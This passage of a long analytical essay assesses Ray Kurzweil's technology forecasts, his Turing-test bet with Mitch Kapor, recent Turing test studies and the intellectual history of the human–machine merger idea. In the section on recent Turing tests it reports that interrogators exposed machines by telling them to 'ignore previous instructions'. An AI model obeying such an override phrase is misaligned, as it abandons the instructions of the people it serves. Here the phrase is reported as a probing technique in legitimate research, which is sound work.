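The gradings aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, and Armstrong doubts that there is any consistent delay. A forecaster's score also tends to rise with time, whether or not he had any insight into timing, because most technologies remain available once invented. A prediction can also come true for reasons the forecaster never considered. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most business meetings to take place remotely by 2019. They didn't, but the pandemic made both predictions true within months of the deadline, as people turned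 to technology they had mostly chosen not to use until then.

### Software, bodies and robots

Kurzweil's record is much better for some subjects than for others. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His 1999 forecasts of speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks also look good now, although several came true only shortly before 2019 or after it. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought his software forecasts were generally much better than those about hardware and biology. The hardware errors included his forecast of carbon-nanotube chips by 2019.

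His forecasts did worst where software had to work with physical objects or bodies. Five statements about virtual reality received a rating of false from every 2019 grader who rated them, including a prediction of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch covering the whole body. When Fortune (2017) asked him for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. Driverless taxis opened to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

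The gap between falling costs and the benefits Kurzweil predicted is clearest in medicine. By his 2024 count, the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, as large an improvement as any he forecast. But he had also written in The Futurist that society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, and that an implanted chip for releasing drugs could be on sale by 2008 if its trials went smoothly. The chip never reached the market. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he now expects "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science adds at least a year of healthy life for every year lived, by 2032, and that scientists are far from convinced. American life expectancy rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79 in 2024, or roughly one month per year.

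Kurzweil limits his law of accelerating returns to information technologies. In 2010 he complained about critics who asked why razors had gone from two blades to four but not to eight, since a razor is not an information technology. He wrote that medicine had just become an information technology. That was true of reading genes but not of making people healthier, because finding out whether a treatment works in the body still takes years. The merger needs both kinds of progress, since it would use a medical device to connect people to software and chips in the cloud.

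### AI came before the nanobots

In 2006 Kurzweil called it a chicken-and-egg question whether human-level AI or advanced nanotechnology would come first. He thought AI could solve nanotechnology's remaining design problems, but nanotechnology could also supply the hardware for AI, and nanobots could scan brains from the inside to show engineers how thinking works. He expected the main nanotechnology breakthroughs around 2025, a few years before human-level AI in 2029, and thought their effects would be widespread and obvious by the mid to late 2020s.

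At the end of 2026, AI is proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but nobody has built a medical nanobot of the kind Kurzweil described. Nanotechnology has had one major medical success, the tiny fatty particles that carried Covid vaccines into cells, but these particles can't steer, compute or send messages. Kurzweil had relied partly on machine parts continuing to shrink, and he expected most electronic and many mechanical technologies to reach the nanometre scale by the 2020s. Chipmakers did shrink their parts that far, but smaller transistors don't solve the problems of moving, powering and assembling a nanobot.

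Kurzweil can still argue that AI will now design the nanobots, since he allowed in the same article that AI might come first. This is a reasonable hope, but it changes the argument, because the date for nanobots would then depend on how much AI can speed up laboratory work and clinical trials, and his curves contain no information about that.

Ray Kurzweil's dates for nanobots in the brain have moved both later and earlier. In 2006 he wrote of "circa-2030 nanobots" that would expand people's minds. He told Fortune (2013) that by the late 2030s there would be conservative nanobot enhancements for memory and immunity "that everyone uses". That forecast is about adoption, so it is naturally later. Around 2015 he again gave 2030, this time for connecting brains to the cloud, as NextShark's *Chief Google Engineer* reported, and in 2016 he called disease-fighting nanorobots "a 2030 scenario" (bdnews24's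 *The Conversation*). By 2024 he was saying "the 2030s", and in summarising his new book he put the link to the cloud in the late 2030s. The forecast on the book's jacket is only that people will be able to connect their brains to AI "by 2045".

The date of the link has slipped by seven or eight years, while the date of the Singularity has stayed the same. That leaves too little time for the extension to grow from the thousandfold he expects at first to a millionfold, which takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at the sixteen-month pace. A link made in 2030 could reach a millionfold by about 2043, but one made in 2038 would not reach it until 2051, unless people started with a larger extension or spent far more on it later.

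### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

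- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The judges and the human candidates must not use machine intelligence to enhance their own, through either an implant or an outside computer. This rule was a precaution against cheating in 2002, but the committee may have to work hard to enforce it by 2029.

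A computer that imitated a human perfectly could still fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random, and each called only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the computer would meet both conditions in 56 percent of trials. Each session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't explain how to combine their results, so the two men could disagree about a mixed outcome.

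On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters estimated in late 2025 that an AI had an 85 percent chance of passing this version of the test before 2030 (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020)).

### Recent Turing tests

Researchers have recently run shorter versions of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without that instruction, it won 36 percent of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23 percent of the time, so the interrogators weren't guessing. In a fifteen-minute version,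 GPT-5 won 59 percent of the time.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) produced the opposite result. It set no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one interrogator in 37. The researchers also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and the interrogators were right in only 16 games out of 37. But GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers had told it to answer in formal language, which is a poor way to imitate a student chatting online. The interrogators took about 14 minutes on average, so lack of time probably doesn't explain why other studies found the machines harder to detect.

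A newer model did well in longer games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because it had seen much less Finnish than English. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, which misled them more often than it helped. With so few games, the true rate of correct answers among judges who decided could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The judges asked only about five questions each, whereas a judge in Kapor's bet could ask a hundred.

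Long interviews with determined judges will be harder for a machine. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its previous instructions, and a two-hour interview leaves plenty of time to try both. Only 12 percent of their games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Far more interrogators made small talk, and not knowing something was a good sign that a witness was human. Bergen concluded that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence (UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*).

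The bet will have a clear result, but whether a machine can pass as a person matters less than it did in 2002. Kapor could win even if machines become better than people at nearly everything, because no company has much reason to train a model to pose as an ordinary person for two hours. Kurzweil could also win with a charming machine that was no use as a scientist.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Today's models don't yet meet Kurzweil's broader definition, which is doing everything a human can, and they are unreliable at open-ended research. But AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis with one mathematician's guidance has already passed most people in some kinds of thinking, and three years remain before Kurzweil's date. Forecasters once expected a much later date. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming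 people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. Both surveys predate the current models, and Musk's estimate this year was about five years. Kurzweil's date now looks about right, and it could be slightly late.

His account of how he reached it is less impressive. In a TED talk quoted by NAB Amplify, he said he predicted 2029 because he had estimated in 1999 that human-level AI would need "about a trillion calculations per second". But a supercomputer in New Mexico had already reached that speed by 1997. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, in which case the Nvidia chip he mentioned in the same talk already achieves half of that.

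### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil still holds to both dates, according to a Hungarian news report from September 2026 (itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). If he is right about 2029, he will deserve much credit for keeping to that date for thirty years while most experts thought it absurdly early, and people should take his forecasts about computing more seriously.

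The arrival of human-level AI would have a smaller effect on the merger forecast. Suppose someone in 2005 gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2029. They gave a merger by 2045 a 10 percent chance if the AI arrived on time and no chance if it didn't, so the merger's overall chance was 5 percent. If the AI arrives on time, that chance rises only to 10 percent, because the remaining doubts are about surgery, neurons and personal identity, which the AI's arrival doesn't settle. Vinge's 1993 forecast would also come true, and he didn't claim that people would have to merge with machines.

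According to AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain. He wrote that brain-scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year and that working models of the brain would follow soon after. If AI had arrived that way, engineers would now know a great deal about how to connect a computer to a neocortex. It arrived through training on text instead, and its skill at writing proofs doesn't change what an electrode can detect in the brain.

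AI may still help by designing better electrodes and decoding their signals, which is the best reason to think that the 2045 forecast is more likely to come true if the 2029 one does. Any such help should be visible early, since a device meant to link healthy people's brains to the cloud in the late 2030s would have to work in animals by about 2030. The human trials alone would take most of the following decade.

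## The thesis in futurist writing

The idea of wiring a brain to a machine is almost a century old, much older than any device that could do it. Kurzweil inherited it from writers who mostly did not predict when it would happen, and who disagreed about what would become of individual people.

### Brains in cylinders

In 1929, the young Cambridge physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, a short book about the far future. He imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, free to dance, write poetry and make love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and attach its nerves to machines. The person could then see by X-rays, hear radio signals and work tools at a great distance, and might live for another 300 or even 1,000 years.

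Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or by radio. He expected such connections to become permanent, so that several people would think as one compound mind. This mind would be practically immortal, because new members would replace the old ones, whose memories the group would already share.

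In Bernal's scheme, machines mostly supply senses and limbs, and the extra intelligence comes from other people. That intelligence would clearly be human, but it is less clear that it would belong to any individual. Bernal conceded that joining minds so closely would impair the ego, and he couldn't say whether they would grow into a single intelligence or into many that came into conflict.

Bernal also anticipated an objection to implants close to Bostrom's, that responsive machines outside the body would do just as well. He answered that sooner or later the unaltered body and brain would hold people back. He thought synthetic parts could replace brain cells without interrupting consciousness, though he gave no argument for this.

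Bernal expected perhaps a tenth of the population, mainly scientists, to transform themselves. The rest might stay behind on Earth in "a human zoo", so well managed that they would never notice. He gave the scheme "about an even chance" but set no date. A newspaper report of the time, *The Man of the Future*, called the book "briskly dogmatic", although Bernal had asked readers to take his account of the new body as a fable.

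### The thinking layer

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, expected minds to join without surgery. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he described a layer of thought growing around the Earth on top of the layer of living things. Radio and television already linked people's minds, he wrote, and the first electronic computers were speeding up their thinking. He saw these machines as parts of a "super-Brain". He welcomed mass unemployment because people freed from labour by machines could take up research, which he thought would become humanity's main occupation.

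He believed that human thought would eventually converge on a single centre, which he elsewhere called the Omega Point and identified with God. This might take "several million years". He also believed that something would survive the end of the world, because people could not go on working if they knew that everything they did would be destroyed. This reasoning from what people need to what will happen carries little weight with anyone who doesn't already share his faith.

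### Moravec's curve

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) introduced machines that could think for themselves. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, plotted the computing power that a dollar had bought since the start of the century. It had grown a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled every two. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion instructions per second, a tenth of his later estimate. On that trend, a supercomputer would match a brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer would do so in forty, in 2029, the year Kurzweil later chose for human-level AI.

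Moravec underestimated how quickly supercomputers would get faster. They had passed 10 trillion calculations per second by 2002, but none ran anything like a human mind, because nobody had written the software.

Hans Moravec wanted people to join the machines so that they wouldn't be left out. He wrote that long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in "baby-talk". He argued that better genes would not be enough, because neurons would never switch as fast as computer components. Moving the brain into a robot body would not be enough either, since it would still be the same brain. He therefore proposed transferring the mind to a computer, layer by layer.

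In Moravec's account, the transferred person would think a thousand times faster and would soon have to turn down her capacity for boredom. She could also merge selected memories with other people's. Because others would always have better skills to offer, "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and identity would lose its present meaning. The person who insisted on taking part would gradually stop being a distinct individual. Moravec wrote openly of a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

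### The Extropians

In the 1990s Max More, a philosophy graduate, led a small Californian movement that made these ideas into a way of life. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates the first version of the movement's principles to 1990. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) looked forward to "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis", along with unlimited lifespans, free markets and migration into space. He mentioned that "some of us" expected the Singularity, and he gave no date for it.

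McClellan visited the Extropians for The Observer and reported in *The Tomorrow People* (1995) that they had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following their mailing list. They had their own handshake, and many had arranged to have their bodies or brains frozen at death. Max More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air as a cure for pollution.

The Extropian movement had more influence than its size suggests. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel counts Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Kevin Kelly and Kurzweil among the well-known people behind it. The Extropy Institute held conferences from 1994 until 2005, the year Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*.

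### What Kurzweil added

| Writer | What joins what | When | What becomes of the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal | brains with machines, then with other brains | no date | a member of a compound mind |
| Teilhard de Chardin | minds with one another, through communication | perhaps millions of years | fulfilled within the whole |
| Moravec | minds with computers, then with other minds | hardware by about 2029 | dissolves into shared memories |
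| More | people with "intelligent technology" | no date | becomes posthuman |
| Kurzweil | each neocortex with the cloud | 2045 | survives, greatly enlarged |

Kurzweil drew most of his material from this literature, including Moravec's curve of computing per dollar over time. He extended the curve to information technology in general and used it to predict a year for the merger itself, while Moravec had predicted dates only for computers and robots. Kurzweil's multiplier for intelligence was a bigger departure, because Moravec's promise of minds that ran a thousand times faster was a claim only about speed.

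He also told a more attractive story, in which his readers could keep their bodies and their individuality instead of living in a cylinder and remembering other people's lives. He has said that "we're going to be funnier, we're going to be better at music," and that we will be sexier. He presents the merger as the next step after phones and pacemakers, which makes it sound like something readers have already begun.

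Kurzweil also tells the story through his own life. The science writer Adam Becker opens *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, with Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father, a conductor who died in 1970 at 57. Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and memories that nanobots collect from Kurzweil's own brain to produce someone he can talk to.

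### Singularitarians

An Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* narrowed it to people who worked to bring one about. Kurzweil later used it for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

That year Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, originally to hasten superintelligence. Within months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to making such a machine safe. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, where Kurzweil spoke regularly. Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also spoke there. Chalmers presented an early version of his argument about proportional growth at the 2009 meeting.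 The institute, under a new name, now campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. It awarded no degrees but ran summer courses and executive training on fast-improving technologies, and asked students to plan ventures that could help a billion people within ten years. An executive could accept all the course material without expecting people to merge with machines, so the university probably did more to spread the law of accelerating returns than to spread the merger thesis.

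### The Rapture for nerds

According to the SF Encyclopedia, the joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" comes from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). It refers to the belief of some Protestants that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Critics have repeated the joke since, often as "the rapture of the nerds".

The historian David Noble had already made a more serious version of the charge in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that since the Middle Ages Western inventors had hoped to recover the perfection Adam lost, and that the same hope drove work on AI and space travel.

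In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) finds that the books of Moravec and Kurzweil have the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation.

| Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer | technology will soon defeat the limits of the body |
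| the change is part of God's plan | the change follows inevitably from evolution |
| the saved receive glorified bodies | minds move into machines and virtual bodies |
| the dead rise | computers re-create the dead |
| God establishes an eternal kingdom | intelligence fills the universe |

The comparison fits uploading better than merging. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex starts the same way, although his plans for his father come as close to resurrection as technology could.

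Geraci also looks at Japan, where Shinto priests performed ceremonies when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In these accounts, machines join the human world without anyone having to leave the body behind. The contrast suggests that the technology alone doesn't determine the story people tell about it, though one comparison between two cultures can't prove that Christianity produced the idea of the Singularity.

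In a 2024 article, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the seven movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and share members, money and a vision of utopia through AI. Some of the evidence is strong. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Goertzel quotes an exchange in which the critic Mark Dery refused to compare people at the bottom of society to failed strains of reptiles, and Moravec answered, "But I would." Still, the history is less uniform than the acronym suggests. Bernal considered selective breeding and dismissed it as too slow and limited. The forecast that brains will connect to computers by 2045 also doesn't depend on Moravec's contempt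 for the poor.

Becker points out that Kurzweil's famous chart of milestones is only a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. He also thinks the forecasts grew out of Kurzweil's refusal to accept death. Kurzweil has said that his father's death first led him to explore what technology might make possible. In his 2005 book he gave a more practical explanation, that he had wanted to time his inventions well. Both can be true, but only the wish to time his inventions gives other people a reason to believe the forecasts.

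Bringsjord and colleagues (2011) call believers in the Singularity "fideists", people who believe on faith without adequate reasons. They add that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as wishful thinking.

### The replies

Kurzweil told a questioner at the 2008 Singularity Summit that the idea "did not start from religion" but from more than thirty years of research on technology trends. He admitted that it could look like a way of transcending human limits, and said that technology in general does this. A contributor to Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* goes further and calls the Singularity "the opposite of religion", because it relies on human ability instead of the supernatural. Max More had already written that faith makes people passive by leading them to wait for somebody else to save them.

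These replies show that the believers don't regard themselves as religious, which Geraci never denied. A better answer is that an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis, but later evidence supported it. The resemblance does matter in one way, because if people find an idea comforting whether or not it is true, the number who believe it is poor evidence for it. The trend in computing prices, by contrast, does not depend on what people hope.

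Kurzweil's forecasts also have dates, so they can fail. But religious movements have set dates too, so how people respond after a date passes tells us more than whether they set one. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven.

Kurzweil meets this standard only in part. He has kept his 2029 and 2045 dates fixed, but his forecasts about his own survival have been less consistent. Becker reports that in 2009 Kurzweil expected technology to be able to give him the body of a 40-year-old by 2024, when he would be 76. In 2024 he said that diligent people would reach longevity escape velocity by 2029, and by 2026 he had moved that date to 2032.

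### Dates within a lifetime

Bernal began his book by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate", which he thought people had never learned to separate. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected some of her colleagues of confusing them. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes neither published nor kept the data.

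Kevin Kelly tried to repeat the exercise in 2007 with predictions of the Singularity. The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, reports that in half the cases the date fell within the author's lifetime, if everyone lived to 100. He proposed a law, that most favourable predictions about future technology will come true just in time for the people who make them. (The other name in the title belongs to Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed a similar pattern.)

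If only half the predictions fit the law, that is weak support, particularly with such long lives. A 40-year-old who expects the Singularity in either thirty or fifty-nine years counts in the law's favour. A better test is whether older people predict shorter waits. If everybody chose the year of their own eightieth birthday, the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in a large collection of predictions about human-level AI, so age explains about 0.03 percent of the variation. But human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts suggests that the law could still hold for uploading and the Singularity, which might save people from dying, but nobody has good data on those predictions.

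Whether Kurzweil fits the pattern depends on which of his predicted dates one checks. He will be 97 in 2045, just inside Kelly's limit but 27 years past Maes's. His date for longevity escape velocity, 2032, matters more to his survival. He will be 84 then, and an American man who is now his age can expect to live to about 87. The date falls within his expected lifetime, as Kelly's law predicts, but one case can't establish a law. Vinge's window for the Singularity ran from 2005 to 2030, and he died in 2024.

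### Lanier's complaint

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, has criticised these ideas from inside the technology industry since his essay "One-Half of a Manifesto" (2000). He argued that software was not improving the way hardware was, and that large programs became brittle and hard to manage. This objection, like Paul Allen's similar one, is much less convincing now that engineers train AI systems on data.

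Lanier's later argument, in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), has held up better. He pointed out that a machine can pass the Turing test either because it has become smarter or because the judge has become easier to impress. Measures of effective intelligence have the same problem. If a writer accepts whatever an assistant suggests and comes to think of that as good writing, her measured output rises even though her standards have fallen.

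Lanier has also argued that people should see large language models as a collaboration among everybody whose work went into the training data. On this view, the intelligence that a merged person gained would be human, as Kurzweil says, but it would belong to millions of other people, who might reasonably ask to be paid for their contributions.

### Scenarios and windows

Many professional futurists avoid naming a year. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell wrote several scenarios for the oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply, so that managers could test their decisions against each one. Bernal did something similar when he described two possible futures, one in which humanity changes together and one in which it splits. Scenarios help people prepare for surprises, but their accuracy is hard to judge because an author who describes four futures can nearly always point to one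 that came close.

Brooks uses a method between the two. In his *predictions scorecard*, which he began in 2018, he predicts that something will happen "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" one, or both. He labels some technologies "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049, when he will be 95. Such forecasts can be proved wrong, and they also show how uncertain their author is. Luu used an existing list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the cases. All those whose predictions were old enough to check had poor records, so most of them would have done better to express a little more uncertainty.

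A single date is especially misleading for something that needs several steps in a row. Suppose a merger requires a safe way into the brain, then a way to read and write millions of neurons, then a way for the brain to use the extra cortex. If each step independently has an equal chance of taking 5 or 15 years, the average total is 30 years, but the actual total can only be 15, 25, 35 or 45. A forecast of 30 years would therefore be wrong in every case, and it would omit the one-in-eight chance that the merger takes 45.
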